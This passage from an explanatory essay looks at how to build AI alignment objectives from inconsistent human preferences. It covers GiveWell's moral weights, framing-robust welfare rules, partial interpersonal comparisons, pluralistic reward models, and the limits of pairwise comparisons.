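The survey helped change GiveWell's weights. The median GiveWell staff member had valued preventing the death of a child under five 50 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell raised this weight to 100 in 2019. As a result, doubling 75 people's consumption for a year went from ranking above saving one child's life to ranking below it.

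GiveWell (2020) still had serious doubts about the answers. It described the questions as very hard and suspected that many people had given the answer that seemed most respectable. Respondents appeared to value seven- and eight-year-olds much more than six- or nine-year-olds, probably because few people had answered about each age. Many respondents valued a life at more than $10 million. GiveWell accepted that this could be a sincere preference but considered it no help in dividing a limited budget.

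For its 2020 weights, GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors how they would choose between saving people of different ages. The donors' answers made up 60% of the new age weights, an earlier set of staff weights made up 10%, and years of life lost, a standard health measure, made up 30%. GiveWell used years of life lost partly as a smoother substitute for the survey. The new weights were about 117 for a child under five who would otherwise die of malaria and 83 for an older person. GiveWell kept the average at 100, so the survey still influenced how it weighed lives against income.

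GiveWell gave the donors' answers the most weight mainly because they looked the most plausible and covered newborns, whom the survey had left out. This was a reasonable way to fill the gap, but GiveWell was using its own judgment to decide whose stated preferences counted and for which question. IDinsight ran a follow-up project in 2025, and in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* it describes the original survey as one important input to the weights.

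Observed choices could not easily have replaced the survey. The respondents' consumption averaged $329 per person, so their spending on safety would mostly have reflected how little they could afford. Their purchases also could not have shown how they would divide a donor's money between saving children in their community and giving cash to its families, because they had never faced that choice.

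## Building an objective from inconsistent and incomparable preferences

GiveWell had to choose moral weights even though it didn't fully trust any of the answers it had collected. AI developers are in the same position when people's answers change with the wording and nobody can say how one person's gain compares with another's. They can keep only the conclusions that hold under every wording, act only when every reasonable way of weighting people leads to the same choice, correct the preferences before using them, or aim at something other than preferences.

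### Choices that hold under every frame

In 2009 the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices. Under their rule, known as unambiguous choice, option A is better than option B for a person if the person never chooses B when A is available, however the choice is presented. If the person chooses A under one description and B under another, the rule doesn't rank the two options. For someone who thinks a hat is worth between $10 and $20, the rule implies that buying it at $8 is good and buying it at $25 is bad, but it doesn't settle whether buying it at $15 is good or bad.

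The rule is attractive because nobody has to decide which of a person's choices were mistakes. It also never produces a cycle. Suppose A were unambiguously better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a better option would always be available. But people do choose something when offered all three, so at least one of the rankings must be false.

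However, the rule gives no ranking where framing matters most. Each new frame that a researcher tests can remove rankings but never add one, so a thorough researcher may end up with very few. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allowed researchers to discard choices made under clearly bad conditions, such as when people misunderstood their options. This restores some rankings, but researchers must again judge what counts as a mistake, which they can't do from behaviour alone.

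### When each person sees only one frame

Applying the rule directly requires observing the same person under several frames, and most datasets record only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, get around this by studying groups. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to one of two frames, and 80% choose A under the first frame and 50% under the second. Assume that the first frame moves some people towards A and nobody away from it. Then:

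- Anyone who chooses A under the second frame would also choose it under the first, so 50% always choose A.
- Anyone who chooses B under the first frame would also choose it under the second, so 20% always choose B.
- The remaining 30% choose whichever option the frame favours.

If consistent choices reflect preferences, about 71% of the people who choose consistently prefer A (50 / (50 + 20)). In the whole population, support for A lies between 50%, if everyone who follows the frame prefers B, and 80%, if they all prefer A. The researcher can calculate these figures without knowing which individuals are consistent.

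Averaging the two results would give 65%, because the average splits the people who follow the frame equally between the options. If half of the voters in a referendum saw each wording and a two-thirds majority was required, A would fail despite having 71% support among voters who ignore the wording. AI developers produce the same kind of average when they randomise the order of two answers to cancel out a habit of picking the first one. Randomising stops the habit from favouring either answer, but the habit still pulls every result towards 50%.

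The calculation is valid only if the frame pushes everyone it affects the same way. Suppose instead that 20% of people choose the opposite of what the frame encourages. The same data would then mean that 30% always choose A, 50% follow the frame and nobody always chooses B. Without the assumption, A's true support could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, so most people could prefer B even though at least half choose A under each frame.

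Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company that changed its pension policy in April 1998. New employees had previously needed to sign up, and the company now enrolled them unless they opted out. Participation rose from 49% to 86%. If the change discouraged nobody from joining, about 63% of employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and 78% of those wanted to join. An estimate for the whole workforce requires an assumption about the other 37%:

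| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| None | 49% to 86% |
| They are no keener to join than consistent employees | 49% to 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 69% |

Employees who choose consistently may not be typical. The best-paid were about 40 percentage points more likely than the worst-paid to choose consistently. Among consistent employees, the best-paid were also about 41 points more likely than the worst-paid to want the pension. A researcher who assumed that everyone else shared the preferences of consistent employees would probably overstate support for the pension.

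An experiment could test this by making people easier or harder to sway, for example by giving some of them less time. In a hypothetical case from the paper, 40% of customers let a company use their data when the default is not to share, and 65% do when the default is to share. Under better conditions for deciding, the figures become 45% and 50%. The share who choose the same way under both defaults rises from 75% to 95%, but only 25% of the newly consistent customers want to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start.

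A choice can be consistent and still be a mistake. An employee who stays out of the pension under both policies because they give too much weight to this month's spending still counts as preferring to stay out. There is some evidence against this explanation for the company as a whole. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and members of the groups least keen on the plan tended to leave sooner.

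The method is least useful when the framing effect is large. In the original disease problem, it would put support for the certain option between 22% and 72%, which doesn't show which program most students preferred. If the students whose choice depended on the wording had no preference at all, the range is also misleading, and the only meaningful figure is the 44% support among the consistent students.

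### Acting only when every weighting agrees

Percentages of this kind reflect the number of people but not how much each of them gains or loses. Comparing one person's gains with another's losses requires a weight for each person, but a developer doesn't have to choose a single set of weights. Amartya Sen suggested in 1970 that comparisons between people could be partial. On this approach, the developer uses a range of weights and ranks one option above another only if its weighted total is higher for every set of weights in the range.

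If the weights can be any positive numbers, the rule amounts to unanimous preference. The weightings can all favour A over B only if nobody prefers B, because a large enough weight on even one person who prefers B would give B the higher total.

Limiting the weights makes the rule more useful. Suppose every person's weight must lie between 1 and k. The weighting least favourable to a change gives a weight of k to everyone who loses and a weight of 1 to everyone who gains. All the weightings therefore favour the change exactly when

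total gains > k × total losses

Suppose moving a clinic would benefit nine people by 2 units each and cost a tenth person 6 units. The gains total 18 and the losses 6, so all the weightings favour the move if k is below 3. The rule is ordinary addition when k is 1 and approaches unanimity as k grows.

This approach suits people who can't agree on an exact exchange rate but can agree that nobody's units count for more than, say, twice anyone else's. If one option ranks above another under every weighting in that range, errors in the weights within the range won't change the decision. The rankings are also transitive, because if A ranks above B and B above C under every weighting, then A also ranks above C under every weighting.

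But the developer still needs to know what to do when the weightings disagree. If k is 5, they don't all favour the same location for the clinic. A system that does nothing in such cases would leave the clinic wherever it already was, which protects people who do well out of the current arrangement, whether or not they have a good claim to it. The answer also depends on k, and preference data can't show whether k should be 2 or 5. Choosing a range is still a comparison between people, though a more modest one than choosing a single number.

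A related approach in AI is to keep several reward models instead of several sets of weights. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models and give each one a share of the total weight. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, models with about 70% of the weight should score the preferred answer higher. A developer can then train a language model on each reward model. With these language models, the developer can show users several answers, let users pick the model that suits them, or choose a model at random according to the weights. A more cautious developer could act only on the preferences that all the reward models share.

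This preserves disagreements that a single score would hide. But the weights represent shares of annotators, not the sizes of anyone's gains, and they can't show how each person's preferences fit together. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The annotators then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly if half ranked the answers B, C, A and half A, C, B. But everyone's second choice, the natural compromise, is B in the first case and C in the second. Halpern and colleagues accept that these splits can't reveal the true mix of preferences, and aim only for a set of models that reproduces them.

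### Correcting preferences before using them

Another response is to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Harsanyi, who gave the best-known argument for adding utilities, thought only such "true" preferences should count. He meant the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to making a good choice.

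Researchers can approximate this by giving people information and asking again, or by showing them the same choice under several descriptions. They can also estimate a bias and remove it, as Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed for medical decisions in 2001. Their method uses prospect theory to estimate how loss aversion and distorted probabilities have affected a patient's answers, then calculates the patient's utilities without those effects.

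Correcting people's choices makes most sense when they would recognise the mistake themselves. Someone who picks a poisonous mushroom because they think it is edible doesn't want to eat poison. Similarly, in Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets, nobody who saw the totals chose the worse combination. An AI system that placed such bets for people should follow the choice they make when they see the totals.

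Framing effects are harder to correct, because the person may not have made a mistake. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that attempts to "purify" preferences assume that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which a faulty psychology distorts. Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even if he had unlimited powers of reasoning and knew exactly how both taste and affect his health, he might still feel more like eating whichever was in front of him. Removing all his errors could therefore leave him just as inconsistent as before.

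This is a strong objection to any method that assumes the corrected answers will be consistent. A developer could avoid the assumption by asking people to reflect and using whatever they conclude, but reflection may create a preference instead of uncovering one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that after people make a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected option less. This happens mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain, which is when a developer would most want them to reflect.

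Two people who start with the same views could therefore reach different conclusions if they hear the arguments in different orders. Their conclusions may still deserve more weight than their first reactions. But the developer has to choose the conditions for reflection, including who presents the arguments, and that choice will influence the result.

### Replacing preferences as the target

Some researchers want to avoid these problems by giving AI systems a target other than human preferences, such as principles fixed in advance. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) call this prescriptive alignment in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, and contrast it with training an AI system to match observed human behaviour. They argue that people are reasonably good at stating rational axioms but bad at following them.

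They argue that more data doesn't fix most survey errors. The available annotators may differ from the people the system will serve. Some people decline to answer, and those who answer may tend to agree with whatever they read or pick the first option. The question may also measure only part of the intended concept. A million more comparisons from the same annotators would reduce random sampling error but would not reduce these other errors.

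The criticism is sound, but axioms can't replace the missing data. Transitivity and independence rule out inconsistent objectives, but they don't determine which consistent objective is right. An AI system with the objective of harming its users could satisfy both. The axioms also don't determine how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

Principles with more content, such as a written list of rules for a chatbot, do favour some outcomes over others, but someone has to decide which principles to include and how to apply them when they conflict. If the developer asks the public, it is measuring preferences again, this time about principles. Rodemann and colleagues keep a role for observation, since they allow principles to use data and support adjusting AI systems in response to human behaviour after deployment.

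Kanwal and Tran propose a different target, which is how AI systems change what people want. They describe preferences as layers of short-term wants, practical goals, long-term identities and abstract values, which can conflict with one another. These layers change as people age, act and use technology. A music service can please a listener by finding songs that suit their taste, or by narrowing their taste to songs it can easily supply. If the service measures only satisfaction, it will count both as successes.

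Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge an AI system partly by how it changes people's preferences. They want those changes to be coherent, well informed and free from manipulation, and want people to endorse them on reflection. But it is hard to decide whether the endorsement of a person's earlier or later self should count. The listener might initially reject a change they would later be glad of, such as learning to enjoy difficult music, or later approve of a change because the manipulation worked. This approach also needs more measurement than ordinary preference satisfaction, since researchers have to follow people over time and allow for changes in how they use rating scales. Researchers could estimate the system's influence by comparing users with similar people who didn't use it, but this wouldn't show whether the influence was good.

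Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. An AI medical assistant, for example, could follow standards of honesty, confidentiality and consent like those that bind doctors. Patients with very different values can often agree on what a doctor may do, even if they would never agree on how to rank all possible outcomes. A system can also follow a norm such as "ask before sharing medical records" without assigning privacy a numerical value and multiplying it by the number of records.

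Role-based norms probably reduce the need for measurement more than the other two targets do, because people only have to accept a limited set of rules instead of valuing every outcome. But they don't remove it. Someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and how much each group's objections count, and the wording of a proposed norm can affect how many people support it. Norms can also conflict, for example when an honest answer about a frightening diagnosis may be cruel, and the developer will need to know how much honesty people would give up for kindness.

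### When one person's priorities conflict

A single person can have the same conflict between honesty and kindness. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who judge an automated system by several priorities at once. In their model, each priority has a weight and its own ranking of decision rules, which specify what the system does in every situation. Even with these weights, the person may be unable to combine the priorities into one verdict. This creates two problems for pairwise comparisons.

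The first is that some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions, while each comparison covers only one decision. Suppose two patients, Ana and Ben, could each benefit from either of two doses of a drug, and someone who cares about equality wants each patient to get one dose. A researcher asks this person who should get the first dose. It should go to Ben if Ana will get the second, and to Ana if Ben will. If the person gives both possibilities equal weight, equality provides no reason to pick either patient.

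Suppose the person gives equality a weight of 95% and helping relatives a weight of 5%, and Ana is their cousin. Equality cancels out of both comparisons, so only the preference for relatives affects the answers. A standard algorithm would infer that the person wants Ana to get both doses. By the person's own weights, giving Ana both doses scores 0.05, while giving each patient one dose scores 0.975.

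Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way, no algorithm can recover its weight from single-decision comparisons, however many it receives. A priority that doesn't cancel exactly can mislead the algorithm. Someone who wants Ana to get slightly more than half the benefit may favour her in each comparison, and the algorithm would then give her all of it.

The same problem can arise with chatbots. A person may want a chatbot to treat supporters of two political parties alike, but an annotator who compares two answers to one prompt can't see how the chatbot answers the other party's supporters. Asking people to compare whole patterns of behaviour would help. In the drug example, a choice between "one dose each" and "both doses to Ana" would reveal the concern for equality.

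The other problem is that a forced choice hides the difference between conflict and indifference. Suppose a runaway trolley will hit either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers. The person has strong reasons on both sides. If it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, they have almost no reason to prefer one to the other. Flanigan and Si represent this by keeping separate totals for the reasons on each side:

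| | Reasons for the first option | Reasons for the second | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother or strangers | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Sandwich or bag | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The numbers here are only illustrative. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts the same nearly even split in both cases. In the new model, a person is indifferent if the total is low, and conflicted if the total is high but the difference is small relative to the total.

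There is some evidence that people experience this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three decisions about who should get a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and eight did so in at least two decisions. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

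An annotator who gives opposite answers to the same question on different days may have no view, or may have strong reasons on both sides. This makes non-attitudes harder to identify in AI training data. Discarding unstable answers makes sense in the first case, but in the second it would remove evidence about the hardest moral trade-offs.

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate what forced choices cost. The simulated people chose between candidates with five features and, when undecided, used one of three shortcuts. The learning algorithm didn't know this and treated every choice as a normal Bradley–Terry response. The table shows how much utility its decisions lost, as a share of the range available:

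| How people chose when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced choices may be good enough for routine decisions. The worst cases are more worrying for a system that allocates kidneys, because a low average loss doesn't help a patient whose case the system gets badly wrong.

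Letting people say that they were undecided also made learning faster in most of the simulations. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for ideal forced choices and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded undecided answers. The largest possible error is 2. An undecided answer rules out many possible weights because it means that the reasons on the two sides either nearly balance or are all weak. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference hardly improved learning further.

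These results come from simulated people who reported their indecision accurately and an algorithm that chose the most useful questions. Real annotators might choose "undecided" to avoid thinking. At the highest levels of indecision, ideal forced choices worked better. The simulations also used only priorities that apply to each decision separately, so an "undecided" button wouldn't recover the concern for equality in the drug example.

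For priorities of that kind, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in their own words how the system should behave, then using comparisons to estimate how much each priority matters. This would let people express concerns that no list of paired answers contains. But the developer would have to turn the descriptions into formulas. A phrase such as "a fair share" could mean equal doses, equal chances or more for the sickest patient, and the person who used it may not have decided which they meant.
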